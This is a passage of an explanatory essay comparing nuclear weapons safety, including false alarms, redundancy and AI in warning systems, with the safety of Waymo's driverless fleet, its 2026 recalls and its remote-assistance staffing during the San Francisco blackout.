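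False alarms are more frequent, but still too few to show that each had only a small chance of ending in a launch. There were at least five in the eight months from October 1979: the three in November and June, one in May 1980 that Brown told Carter about, and one on 3 October 1979, when a warning system reported a submarine missile off Oregon. Odom, the aide who took the four a.m. call about the October alarm, wrote that it made him "wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes", as quoted in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022). If all five alarms had the same chance of ending in a launch, their harmless outcome would rule out, with 95% confidence, only a chance above 45%. Even a hundred harmless alarms would be consistent with a 3% chance each time.

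Nobody thinks the chance was anywhere near 45%, because we know how officers resolved each alarm and can judge whether the same method would work again. That judgement depends on the circumstances. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* points out that relations with Moscow were fairly calm in November 1979, so officers were sceptical from the start. Sagan argued that the alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have gone much worse if they had happened during a political crisis or if one had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

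Analysts can also estimate the risk with event trees, but they may leave out a scenario. Rowan, in Ahn and colleagues, notes that the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, recommended against relying on such estimates to improve security at nuclear weapons sites.

### Are such accidents normal?

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so small faults combine in ways nobody foresaw. They are also tightly coupled, meaning that one step follows another too quickly for anyone to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because the structure of the system causes them, even without unusual carelessness.

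Sagan tested this idea against the nuclear record and found events that fit it. On 28 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, operators at a radar in New Jersey were running a test that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a satellite appeared on the same screen. They warned Strategic Air Command that a missile was heading for Florida. The other radars that might have checked this were not working, and nobody had told the operators to expect the satellite. The warning proved false when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion. Simulated data reached a live warning display again 17 years later, which suggests that the organisation had not learned much.

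High-reliability theorists hold that organisations can run dangerous systems safely for long periods if leaders put safety first, train people constantly and provide backups. According to Hayes, they stress that American nuclear command left enough time to recover from near misses. Their best evidence is that officers recovered every time. NORAD also learned something, since it sent up fighters during the false alarm of November 1979 but not during the one in June 1980. Brown drew on this view when he assured Carter that the people reading the data left "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken".

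Brown's assurance goes beyond the evidence, which shows that people caught a handful of false alarms in peacetime. Marshall Shulman, a senior adviser at the State Department, wrote that false alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

The two schools disagree less about what governments should do. Coupling is partly a matter of choice, and in the late 1970s American planners tightened it by adding an option to launch missiles while under attack. In a memo from the autumn of 1979, published by the National Security Archive (2019), Odom objected that the warning systems were "just not good enough" to support this option and that the missiles would hit Soviet silos that were already empty. Sagan wanted governments to take missiles off this kind of alert, cut the number of weapons, and keep nuclear weapons away from warning sites. The 1968 crash near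 Thule shows the reason for keeping them apart, since the base had a warning radar and a detonation there could have looked like the start of an attack. Governments have adopted part of this advice. American strategic warheads fell from about 12,300 in 1990 to a treaty limit of 1,550 in 2018.

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives most of the credit to conservative engineering. In *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (2019), she praises simple mechanical devices that engineers can fully understand, such as the strong and weak links, and the decision to keep software out of them. She argues that many modern accidents happen without any part failing. In one planned test, a Navy pilot tried to fire a dummy missile at another aircraft. The software was designed to switch to a better-placed missile if something was in the way,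 so when an antenna blocked the dummy, the software fired a live missile instead.

Leveson's explanation fits the weapons better than the warning system. From 1972 NORAD ran its sensor data through a network of computers, and the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 came from that network. Staff stopped them by bypassing the computers and checking simpler sources. Leveson and Sagan largely agree about complexity, although she has more faith in better design methods.

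### When more safeguards mean less safety

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the sites less secure, for three reasons.

Adding a safeguard can introduce a new way for all the others to fail. A fourth engine makes an aircraft less likely to lose all power, but that engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, a new guard could use their access to steal nuclear material. This added risk can outweigh the benefit, as a hypothetical example illustrates. Suppose a site has a 10% chance of facing an outside attack, every five guards halve the attackers' chance of success, and each guard has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing the material.

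| Guards | Outsiders succeed | A guard steals | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.50% | 0.10% | 2.60% |
| 20 | 0.63% | 0.20% | 0.83% |
| 40 | 0.04% | 0.40% | 0.44% |
| 80 | almost 0 | 0.80% | 0.80% |

The total is lowest with about 35 guards. With 40, halving the chance that a guard becomes a thief would cut the total to 0.24%, which adding any number of guards could not do.

People also do less when they know that others share the task, which Sagan called social shirking. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, the design researcher Norman (2004) applies this to the Genesis spacecraft, which crashed apparently because someone had installed switches upside down. More than 100 people had taken part in its reviews, and Norman suspects that a smaller group would have caught the error. The checks at Minot may have failed in a similar way, and the two-person rule has the same weakness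 if each officer relies on the other to check.

Finally, people who feel safer take more risks, as when drivers wearing seat belts go faster. Sagan called this overcompensation. Norman adds that conscientious workers will defeat a safeguard that stops them from doing their job, for example by propping open a locked door. The Air Force's decision to bypass a bomb's safety device on its older fighters was somewhat similar.

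Several specialists replied to Sagan. Bunn's *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (2004) focuses on how effective each guard is, and on what might raise as well as lower this as the force grows. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* summarises this reply and others. George Apostolakis, a risk analyst, doubted that extra guards count as redundancy, since one guard often cannot do the whole job. Yellman thought Sagan had overstated the pitfalls. These replies do not refute Sagan's mechanisms, but they shift the dispute to how many guards to use. In the table, going from 10 guards to 20 cuts the risk by two-thirds, and only a site that already has plenty of guards would be worse off with more.

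Ghaffarzadegan then built a computer simulation in which officials hire guards whenever the public feels unsafe. The capacity to vet and supervise guards stays fixed, so each new recruit makes infiltration easier. Security improves at first, then falls before it reaches the target. The public notices, officials hire again, and security falls further until the money runs out. Ghaffarzadegan (2008) concluded that the simulation supported two of Sagan's three mechanisms. Shared failures made the system backfire, while shirking wasted effort and made shared failures worse. Overcompensation did not backfire by itself, but it left the system more exposed to shared failures.

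The simulation shows that Sagan's argument is consistent, but it doesn't show how strong the effects are at any real site, because Ghaffarzadegan had no data on actual guards. The backfire also depends on officials hiring guards without ever adding supervisors. An official who expanded vetting along with the guard force would avoid much of it.

### AI in warning and intelligence

In the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran, an American intelligence report identified a Chinese ship in the Middle East as carrying components for nuclear weapons, and the military prepared to intercept it. Officials called off the operation after finding that an AI chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo, according to *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (The Straits Times, 2026). CNN broke the story in September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence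 report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). One of its four anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war". *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) adds that military planes were already in the air and that it is not clear how anyone discovered the mistake.

The boarding would not have been a nuclear strike, but it could have led to a clash between two nuclear powers. The dual-sensor rule covers missile launches, and nothing in the published accounts suggests anyone had to find a second source for the claim about the cargo. People made every decision, so a requirement for human control would have been met. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question their sources, but that AI makes it easier to feel confident while knowing less about where the information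 came from.

Human and automated checks can both fail if they rely on the same outdated data. On 28 February 2026 an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Keating attributes the strike to old data in an AI-assisted targeting system, but according to sources in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), people were at fault. Either way, a second program or officer using the same old record would probably have reached the same conclusion as the first.

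AI might also prevent false alarms. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software from the defence company Northrop Grumman that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. Other tools could compare a suspected launch with records of real ones, or spot a faulty sensor from odd readings. Such a tool could well have flagged the random numbers of June 1980. The simulation of November 1979 would have been harder to catch because it was built to look like a real attack.

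If AI examines each sensor's data separately, officers can still see whether two sensors agree, but if it merges all the data into one score, they may not know whether a high score reflects two sensors or one very strong signal. Richter and Tom think that Chinese researchers favour merging, partly because it is faster, and that China probably has no firm dual-sensor rule. But they rely mostly on published journals, and a state might well keep such a rule secret. One Chinese expert, writing in the military's own newspaper in 2021, cited the false alarms of 1980 and 1983 as reasons not to automate retaliation.

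Leveson (2019) would keep AI out of nuclear command altogether because nobody could show that it was trustworthy enough. AI systems have since become far more capable, but better average performance does not answer her objection. In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), Isabelle Williams says AI is already entering nuclear work through intelligence, targeting and cyber operations. She calls on every nuclear-armed state to hold new fail-safe reviews, which are regular, independent examinations of how its weapons might be used by accident, by mistake or without authority. Earlier reviews may have assumed that systems behave as designed and that staff can test them adequately. Williams doubts that either assumption still holds. She adds that developers of advanced AI and nuclear staff rarely understand each other's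 fields.

Such reviews could trace which warnings and intelligence reports depend on a model's output, and whether anyone can check them another way. Officials may resist letting outsiders conduct the reviews. A memo from about 1980, printed in the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1977–1980, Volume IV, National Security Policy*, opposed a study of the missile-warning system on the ground that outside experts would "turn the system into a circus or analysts' amusement park".

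## How does the safety of a driverless fleet differ from that of a nuclear arsenal?

Most nuclear safeguards rely on the weapon being off almost all the time, but a driverless car is useful only when it is driving, which is also when it is dangerous.

A driverless fleet and a nuclear arsenal can be similar in size, so the number of machines is not the main difference. Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,488 cars in November 2026. The American stockpile held 3,748 warheads in September 2023, by the government's count.

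| | Nuclear arsenal | Driverless fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Normal condition | Off | Driving |
| Time to decide | Minutes | Fractions of a second |
| Harm from failure | One irreversible disaster | Many smaller crashes |
| Who is nearby | Guards and crews on closed bases | Anyone on a public street |
| Safe state | Unarmed, anywhere | Stopped, but only in a suitable place |
| Record to learn from | A few dozen accidents and false alarms | Hundreds of millions of miles |

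A president under attack may have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch, which is still long enough for a phone call and an authentication code. A car at 65 miles an hour covers 95 feet every second, so a person asked to approve a swerve could not identify the hazard in time. Two people can jointly approve the software a car runs, but they do not have time to approve each action it takes.

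Not launching a nuclear weapon is almost always right, so designers can make every safeguard favour not launching. A driverless car has no such default, because failing to brake for a child could kill the child, while braking hard for a plastic bag can cause a pile-up. The car faces both risks whenever it is driving.

Weapon designers can also choose what their switches respond to. A strong link, for example, responds only to a pattern of pulses that accidents do not produce, whereas a driverless car has to respond to whatever is on the street, including a knocked-over cone.

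Unlike a nuclear force, a driverless fleet gives its operator a steady supply of failures small enough to study. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and two federal agencies opened investigations, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). But harms stay small and separate only if the cars fail separately. A bad update on 4,488 cars could cause many crashes in one afternoon, which would make the fleet's risk more like an arsenal's.

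### When stopping is not safe

An unarmed bomb can lie in a field for days, but a car that stops in the fast lane of a freeway may be hit from behind within seconds, and one that stops at a junction can block an ambulance. Stopped Waymo cars obstructed streets during a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025.

A driverless car that reaches deep water on a fast road is in danger whether it stops suddenly or drives on. Carmakers and operators report safety defects to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car safety regulator. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo cars on faster roads might slow down but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that they might be unable to cross. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA (2026) noted that a full remedy was still in development. Waymo had meanwhile tightened its weather limits and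 updated its maps so that its cars would meet fewer floods.

A stopped car also has to stay stopped. The weak link in a warhead melts and can never work again, whereas a stopped car's software keeps deciding, many times a second, whether to move. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped for a school bus and then set off while its red lights were still flashing. The report also mentions features meant to keep the cars from holding up priority vehicles, which suggests that these features helped cause the error. Claims Journal describes a similar failure, a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's hand signals until something briefly obstructed the officer.

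*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Lala, 2019), a talk by an engineer who designed fault-tolerant computers for submarines and spacecraft, distinguishes between fail-safe and fail-operational systems. A fail-safe system can disengage and stop safely after one fault, while a fail-operational system continues its safety-critical job. An aircraft's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in the air. A car falls in between, since it has to keep working only until it reaches a safe place, which takes a short time and can be done at reduced speed.

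### Backups inside the car

Redundancy is much more effective when the backup only has to work for a short time. For example, a car's main computer and its backup might each fail once in 10,000 hours, but the backup needs only two minutes to bring the car to a safe stop.

- main computer fails: 0.0001 per hour
- backup fails during those two minutes: 0.0001 × 2/60 ≈ 0.0000033
- both: about 1 in 3 billion per hour

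Early jumbo jets had the same advantage. Lala notes that the systems that landed them in zero visibility had to be extremely reliable for only two or three minutes.

The figure assumes that the backup was working when the main computer failed. If the car tests its backup only once every 1,000 hours, the backup will on average have gone 500 hours without a test, and there is a 5% chance that it has already failed. The chance of losing both is then 1 in 200,000 per hour, about 15,000 times higher. Backups therefore need constant self-tests.

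A driverless car duplicates more than its computers. It typically has a second way to brake and to steer, and a separate power supply because a car with no power cannot pull over. Its sensors also overlap, since each type has different weaknesses. Cameras read signs and colours but struggle with glare. Radar measures speed well through fog but gives a coarse picture. Lidar uses laser pulses to build a detailed shape but cannot read a sign. The dual-sensor rule for missile warnings follows the same reasoning.

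Missile-warning officers can wait when their sensors disagree, because waiting is normally the safe choice. Car designers must decide in advance what the car will do if the radar shows an object and the camera does not. Requiring both sensors to agree before the car brakes reduces needless braking but makes the car miss more obstacles, just as requiring two launch keys makes an unauthorised launch less likely but a failure to carry out a valid order more likely.

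MCAS, an automatic system on Boeing's 737 MAX, lacked this overlap. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle of its nose to the airflow, but MCAS read only one of them on each flight. When that sensor failed, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Two crashes killed 346 people. Boeing later changed the software to use both sensors.

ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electronics in road vehicles, requires engineers to rate each hazard by how badly it could injure people, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver could keep control. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D the most demanding. Engineers cannot count on a driver to keep control of a driverless vehicle, so the levels rise.

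Meeting level D takes the most rigorous design and testing methods, which are expensive. The standard therefore lets engineers split a level D requirement between two parts, either both developed to level B or one to level C and the other to level A. Each part must be able to meet the requirement by itself. The engineers must also show that the two are sufficiently independent, by looking for shared causes of failure, such as a common power supply, and for faults that could spread from one part to the other.

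This resembles Sandia's pairing of two subsystems, but the letters measure the care taken in development, so two levels of B cannot be multiplied like probabilities. The numerical target for random hardware failures applies to the whole system and stays the same when engineers split the requirement. At level D, it is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours of operation. By Lala's figures, Americans driving at an average of 40 miles an hour suffer about one death in two million hours, so the limit for hardware failures is about one-fiftieth of the current death rate.

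Both the standard and the backups deal with parts that break. A second computer can take over if the first one fails, but if both run the same driving software, they will misjudge the same situations. A separately written program would help somewhat, but it might well make the same mistake. The car industry has a separate standard, ISO 21448, for systems that work as built but are still unsafe because the design was not good enough.

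### The closed lanes

Waymo's trouble with closed freeway lanes in 2026 was a failure of this second kind. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which rests on information from Waymo, gives the early history. On 11 April one car in Phoenix drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone, and on 19 April five more did the same. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it improved how its cars handled closures. On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June its safety board decided on a recall.

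In some cases the software had failed to recognise the construction zone, and in others it had put too much weight on avoiding other hazards. Extra sensors would not have prevented the second kind of failure, because a car can detect every cone correctly and still drive between them.

Waymo filed the recall on 17 June for 3,871 cars and reported that all of them had the defect. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them more priority and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also made its remote staff better able to help a car that had entered one. Every car had the fix by 29 June. Freeway driving had begun to resume on 25 June, although Barmann (2026), in *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280*, dates the return to late July and early August, which may be when passengers could ride again.

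Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo cars entered closed lanes eight more times. On 6 November the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall notice (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

In the same period a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to get past two highway patrol cars that were weaving across the lanes to hold back traffic. Rivers (2026) adds in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that the car briefly drove onto the shoulder.

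Accounts of that week differ. California's Department of Motor Vehicles cited an incident in which three cars entered a closure near Burlingame. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that the department's spokesman dated this to 5 November and the patrol incident to 6 November. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) places both in the following week, which fits the federal date of 9 November for the last three entries. If the spokesman's dates are right, the Burlingame entries came before the update. Either way, the federal notice lists three entries after the update.

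California barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on its freeways from 11 November, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". The state cited the corrective measures taken after May, which had not prevented a repeat. The ban will last until Waymo shows that it has fixed the problem. The same day, Waymo stopped offering freeway rides everywhere, but kept testing on freeways with specialists at the wheel. On 19 November it filed a recall for the closed lanes, with no final fix. A second recall that day covered the failure with hand signals, which Waymo had already corrected.

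The federal counts of cars differ because they cover different groups at different dates. The flood recall in May covered 3,791 cars, all of which had received an interim update by 20 April. The June recall covered 3,871 cars with Waymo's fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a driver, the newest dating from 19 May. The November recalls covered 4,488 cars of the fifth and sixth generations, which appears to be the whole fleet. Some accounts of the November recalls mistakenly use the June figure of 3,871.

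Of the 13 entries in April and May, 12 happened on two days. Closures that led one car into an error evidently led the next into it too. A badly marked closure might also mislead several human drivers, but people differ in eyesight, caution and local knowledge, whereas cars with the same software are likely to respond the same way in the same place. In the beta-factor model, nearly all the failures from such an error are shared.

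Keeping the cars off freeways did stop the entries on passenger rides. Like the early practice of keeping the nuclear core out of the bomb, it works even if nobody understands the fault. But Waymo had to give up its freeway service, including trips to San Francisco's airport. Grounding the cars also reduces safety in a way that locking away a bomb does not, because the passengers still travel, usually in a car with a human driver.

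### What 270 million miles can show

Waymo answers doubts about safety with its crash record. In an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, the company found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (November 2026). Rivers cites a company figure of 95% fewer serious crashes.

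Chance is unlikely to explain a gap of that size. Suppose comparable drivers would have had 1,000 injury crashes over the same distance. An 82% reduction would leave 180, and chance would rarely change that count by more than about 27 in either direction. Even with 27 more crashes, the reduction would be about 79%.

The result depends more on the choice of comparison drivers. An average for all drivers includes people who are drunk, texting or exhausted, and a company spokesperson told Gizmodo, in a statement that Wilkins reprints, that Waymo reduces crashes caused by "human impairment, distraction, or error". That is a real benefit, but many taxi passengers would otherwise have a sober professional driver in a modern car, which is a harder standard to beat. The comparison also has to cover similar roads. Freeway service was still limited in the first half of 2026, and Waymo halted it for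 more than a month from 19 May, so most of the 270 million miles were probably on city streets. The 82% figure is therefore weak evidence about safety on freeways, where the November trouble occurred.

Crash counts also leave out near misses. Construction workers might have been standing in the closed lanes that Waymo's cars entered eleven times in the autumn, but Waymo reported no collisions or injuries, so none of those entries would add to its count of injury crashes. In 2019, Lala called much of the evidence for driverless cars "simplistic, non-scientific data" and asked who was recording wrong decisions that happened not to cause an accident. He also doubted that prototypes in easy conditions could represent finished cars, but that objection is much weaker now that Waymo's miles come from driverless cars on public roads.

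Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so they need far more miles. The American rate was 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles in 2016, or about 1.2. The rule of three gives the distance that a fleet must drive without a death to show that it is at least as safe:

- 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles = 0.000000012 per mile
- 3 ÷ 0.000000012 = 250 million miles

Waymo's 270 million miles would be just enough to show that its cars are as safe as human drivers if nobody had died in a crash involving one of them. A single death would raise the requirement to about 395 million miles. The national rate counts every death regardless of fault, so a fair comparison would have to include a death caused by a speeding driver who hit a driverless car waiting at a red light. Showing that the cars are five times safer than human drivers would take 1.25 billion miles without a death.

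Lala doubts that matching human drivers is enough. A fleet ten times safer than people, driving every mile in America, would still kill about ten people a day, and he thinks society will not readily accept machines killing some people so that others may live. He wants car makers to aim for the safety of airliners. He is probably right about the public reaction, but if driverless cars are already much safer than the people they replace, each year spent bringing them up to airline standards is a year in which people die in crashes that the cars would have avoided. Delaying a nuclear weapon to make it safer has no comparable drawback, apart from a possible loss of deterrence.

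### Do old miles count after an update?

Many versions of the software drove the 270 million miles, and tomorrow's cars may run a version that has driven hardly any of them. Under the strict rule for testing software, the count of failure-free operation restarts after each repair.

If each of Waymo's 4,488 cars drives 150 miles a day, which is a guess, the fleet covers about 670,000 miles daily and needs a little over a year to reach 250 million. No software version is likely to stay in use that long. Waymo replaced the software behind the school-bus error after eleven weeks, and another update replaced the June freeway fix within about four months. By the time the three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November, the latest update would have had about two million miles behind it. Two million miles without a death can rule out only death rates more than about 125 times the human rate.

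The strict rule goes too far, because taken literally it would mean that nobody could ever show that a regularly updated fleet is safe. An update that changes how a car responds to cones probably leaves its handling of pedestrians mostly unchanged, so the miles driven before the update are still good evidence about pedestrians. The strength of that evidence depends on whether engineers can show what the update did not change. They can replay recorded drives through the new version and look for differences, although the other drivers in a recording cannot react when the car does something new.

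Miles driven before a software update are weakest as evidence about the behaviour the update was meant to correct. Waymo installed a fix after its vehicles made errors around school buses, and most of the violations that federal investigators are now examining occurred after the company said the fix was in place.

A small chance of a bad update can also outweigh a good average. Suppose a fleet normally has 0.2 deaths per 100 million miles, a sixth of the human rate, but one update in 100 introduces a fault that raises the rate to 10 until the next version replaces it.

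- good updates: 0.99 × 0.2 ≈ 0.2
- bad updates: 0.01 × 10 = 0.1
- total: about 0.3 deaths per 100 million miles

Rare bad updates cause a third of all deaths, but a fleet could drive for years before receiving one, and until then its safety record would not reflect the risk. If the operator detected and withdrew bad updates in a tenth of the usual time, their share of deaths would fall to about 5%.

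## Can remote staff check the decisions of a whole fleet?

Remote staff cannot check most of what a driverless fleet does, because they see only the situations that a car's software refers to them. These staff, called remote assistance agents, respond to requests from the software but do not steer the car. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). The fleet drove more than four million miles a week, or about 340 miles for every hour an agent worked. Nobody watches a particular car, so if the software fails to recognise a construction zone and therefore sends no request, no agent has the chance to correct the mistake.

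### What the agents do

A car sends a request to a remote agent when its software finds a situation ambiguous, and sometimes when it could safely go ahead without help. In an example from Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), cones are arranged unusually and the car asks which lane they close. The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind to see what just happened. The agent can answer the question, ask the car to use a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, propose a path. The software stays in control and can reject the advice.

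Waymo told Senator Ed Markey in a February 2026 letter that its remote agents take seconds on average to answer a car's question, and that the software settles the vast majority of questions itself before an agent replies. But cars do stop and wait for answers to some questions, including those about traffic signals that have lost power.

Other companies use remote staff differently. May Mobility's agents can suggest a manoeuvre or approve one that the vehicle proposes. Aurora designs its driverless trucks to pull over safely if nobody answers. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles an hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Markey's office.

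A missile crew's check is far easier than a remote agent's. The crew only has to see whether the codes in a rare message match its own, and if it does nothing, the missile stays safely in its silo. A remote agent has to answer a stream of different questions about streets that may change while the agent is working. If the agent does nothing, the car may stay in the middle of a junction, where it is not safe.

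### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco on a Saturday afternoon. The outage began at 1:09 p.m. and peaked two hours later at about 130,000 customers, according to Smart Cities Dive (2025).

Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. The software sometimes asks a remote agent to confirm that crossing is safe. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the company introduced these confirmations as a precaution early in its deployment. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

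Waymo (2026) gave fuller figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless taxi services. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars drove in the affected area. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests to remote staff rose far above normal, and answers slowed down. Some cars waited for answers at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m. Waymo stopped offering rides and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to depots. It counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, some of them due to other causes such as ordinary traffic. Over 96% of the stops ended when the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car in the rest.

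The city's account is in *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written also on behalf of the fire, police and emergency departments. At 5:14 p.m. a dispatcher sent out an ambulance, which came upon a disabled Waymo car on the way and arrived 40 minutes late. Another Waymo blocked Grant Avenue as a fire crew tried to reach a burning building. Firefighters at the substation had to move a third car.

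Dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for emergency services 31 times and spent over two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Waymo told a city hearing in March 2026 that the surge in requests had also delayed the hotline, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. This was a common-cause failure, because the hotline for reporting stuck cars failed for the same reason that the cars were stuck.

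The two accounts differ on several points.

| | Waymo | San Francisco |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the trouble | About 5 p.m. | Firefighters met a blocking car at 2:20 p.m.; hotline calls began at about 3 p.m. |
| Cars moved by emergency crews | Two | At least four |
| How long cars blocked the road | Withheld | Impossible to measure without Waymo's data |
| Action needed from the commission | None on this event | Compulsory emergency plans and exercises |

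The city's earlier start time is convincing because it comes from dispatch records, but a few early incidents are consistent with a surge at 5 p.m. The city's count of moved cars is probably also more accurate, since Waymo reported only the cases it knew of. Some reports overstated the number of cars affected. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) describes more than 1,500 confused robotaxis, but that figure is the number of stops.

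Waymo called the blackout a novel challenge, but Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the failure entirely foreseeable. He told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars. The city's records support his view. During an earlier emergency, in June 2025, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on calls to the hotline without an effective response, until the mayor texted Waymo.

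Soon after the event, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith considered other explanations in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*. The cars might have lost their wireless connection in the power cut, or they might have rejected every answer the agents gave. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) did report damage to mobile networks. But Smith also suspected that companies manage their queues badly, and Waymo's later account points to the queue.

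### How the queue grows

A modest rise in requests can overwhelm the staff. In an invented example, a company has 1,000 cars in a city and 100 agents, who each take 40 seconds to answer a request.

- one agent answers 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 requests a minute
- 100 agents answer 150 requests a minute

On an ordinary day each car sends a request every ten minutes, so about 100 arrive each minute. If the cars send them independently, more than 150 will arrive in the same minute only about once every year and a half. The company could reasonably conclude that it has plenty of staff.

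In a blackout, each car meets a dark signal every four minutes and sends a request each time. Requests now arrive at 250 a minute while the agents still clear 150, so the queue at first grows by 100 a minute. Growth slows because a waiting car cannot send another request. The queue stops growing at 400 cars, when the other 600 send just 150 requests a minute. By then each car waits about 2 minutes 40 seconds at every dark junction, and two-fifths of the fleet is standing still.

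Each car sends only two and a half times as many requests as usual. The staffing plan fails because it relies on some cars sending few requests while others send many, and the blackout makes them all send more at once. The example also leaves out the possibility that stopped cars block each other. Smith noticed this happening with some Waymo cars, so an agent might answer a car that still could not move.

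Much of the concern in Congress has instead been about distance, since some of Waymo's agents are 8,500 miles away in the Philippines, as Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026) reports. Waymo puts the typical one-way delay at 250 milliseconds for agents abroad and 150 for those in the United States. The extra tenth of a second is trivial compared with a queue that lasts minutes, though distance would matter much more if the agents were steering.

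### How well do people catch a machine's mistakes?

A remote agent's quick answer can be wrong. On 12 January 2026 an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for an oncoming school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, says that the car sent a request asking whether this was a school bus with active signals, and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, without crashing.

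The car behaved correctly until it consulted a remote agent, whose wrong answer was enough to make it move. Under a two-person rule, the car could have moved only if the agent approved and its own software also determined that the way was clear. Requiring both would also leave more cars stopped behind buses that had already switched off their lights.

All seven companies that Markey questioned said their software would ignore dangerous advice, and this case is evidence against that assurance. Markey's office wonders whether the agent lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. Neither is likely, because the agents with only foreign licences work abroad, and a fraction of a second's delay would not hide a stationary bus. The wording of the question put to the agent may have mattered more, because it combined two questions, and a bare "No" does not show whether the agent doubted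 the bus or the signals.

One case cannot give an error rate, and outsiders cannot calculate one because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their agents intervene. Waymo scores its agents on correctness and speed, reviews a sample of their answers and withdraws an agent's certification immediately after a mistake. But agents could score well and still miss the software's errors. If the software's best guess is wrong in 10 cases out of 1,000, an agent who always agrees with it will be right 99% of the time and catch none of the errors. A company could test for this by mixing in recorded cases where the software was wrong and counting how many the agents catch.

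The live video lets agents check the street for themselves, much as American officers in 1979 checked the raw satellite data. But the 3D picture shows only what the software has detected, so an agent who relies on it will probably repeat the software's mistakes.

### Rules on remote staff

California adopted detailed rules for driverless vehicles in April 2026. Since 1 July, companies have had to answer calls from emergency officials within 30 seconds. Officials can also close an area to driverless cars, and companies must direct their cars to leave within two minutes (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). Remote assistants must be trained, hold a driving licence, which can be foreign, and be able to immobilise a car. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor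 Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists these requirements but mentions no minimum number of agents per car.

The 30-second limit applies to calls from firefighters but not to requests from cars, so a company could meet it with a separate telephone team while hundreds of cars waited at junctions. That would still be an improvement on December, when the emergency calls averaged five minutes.

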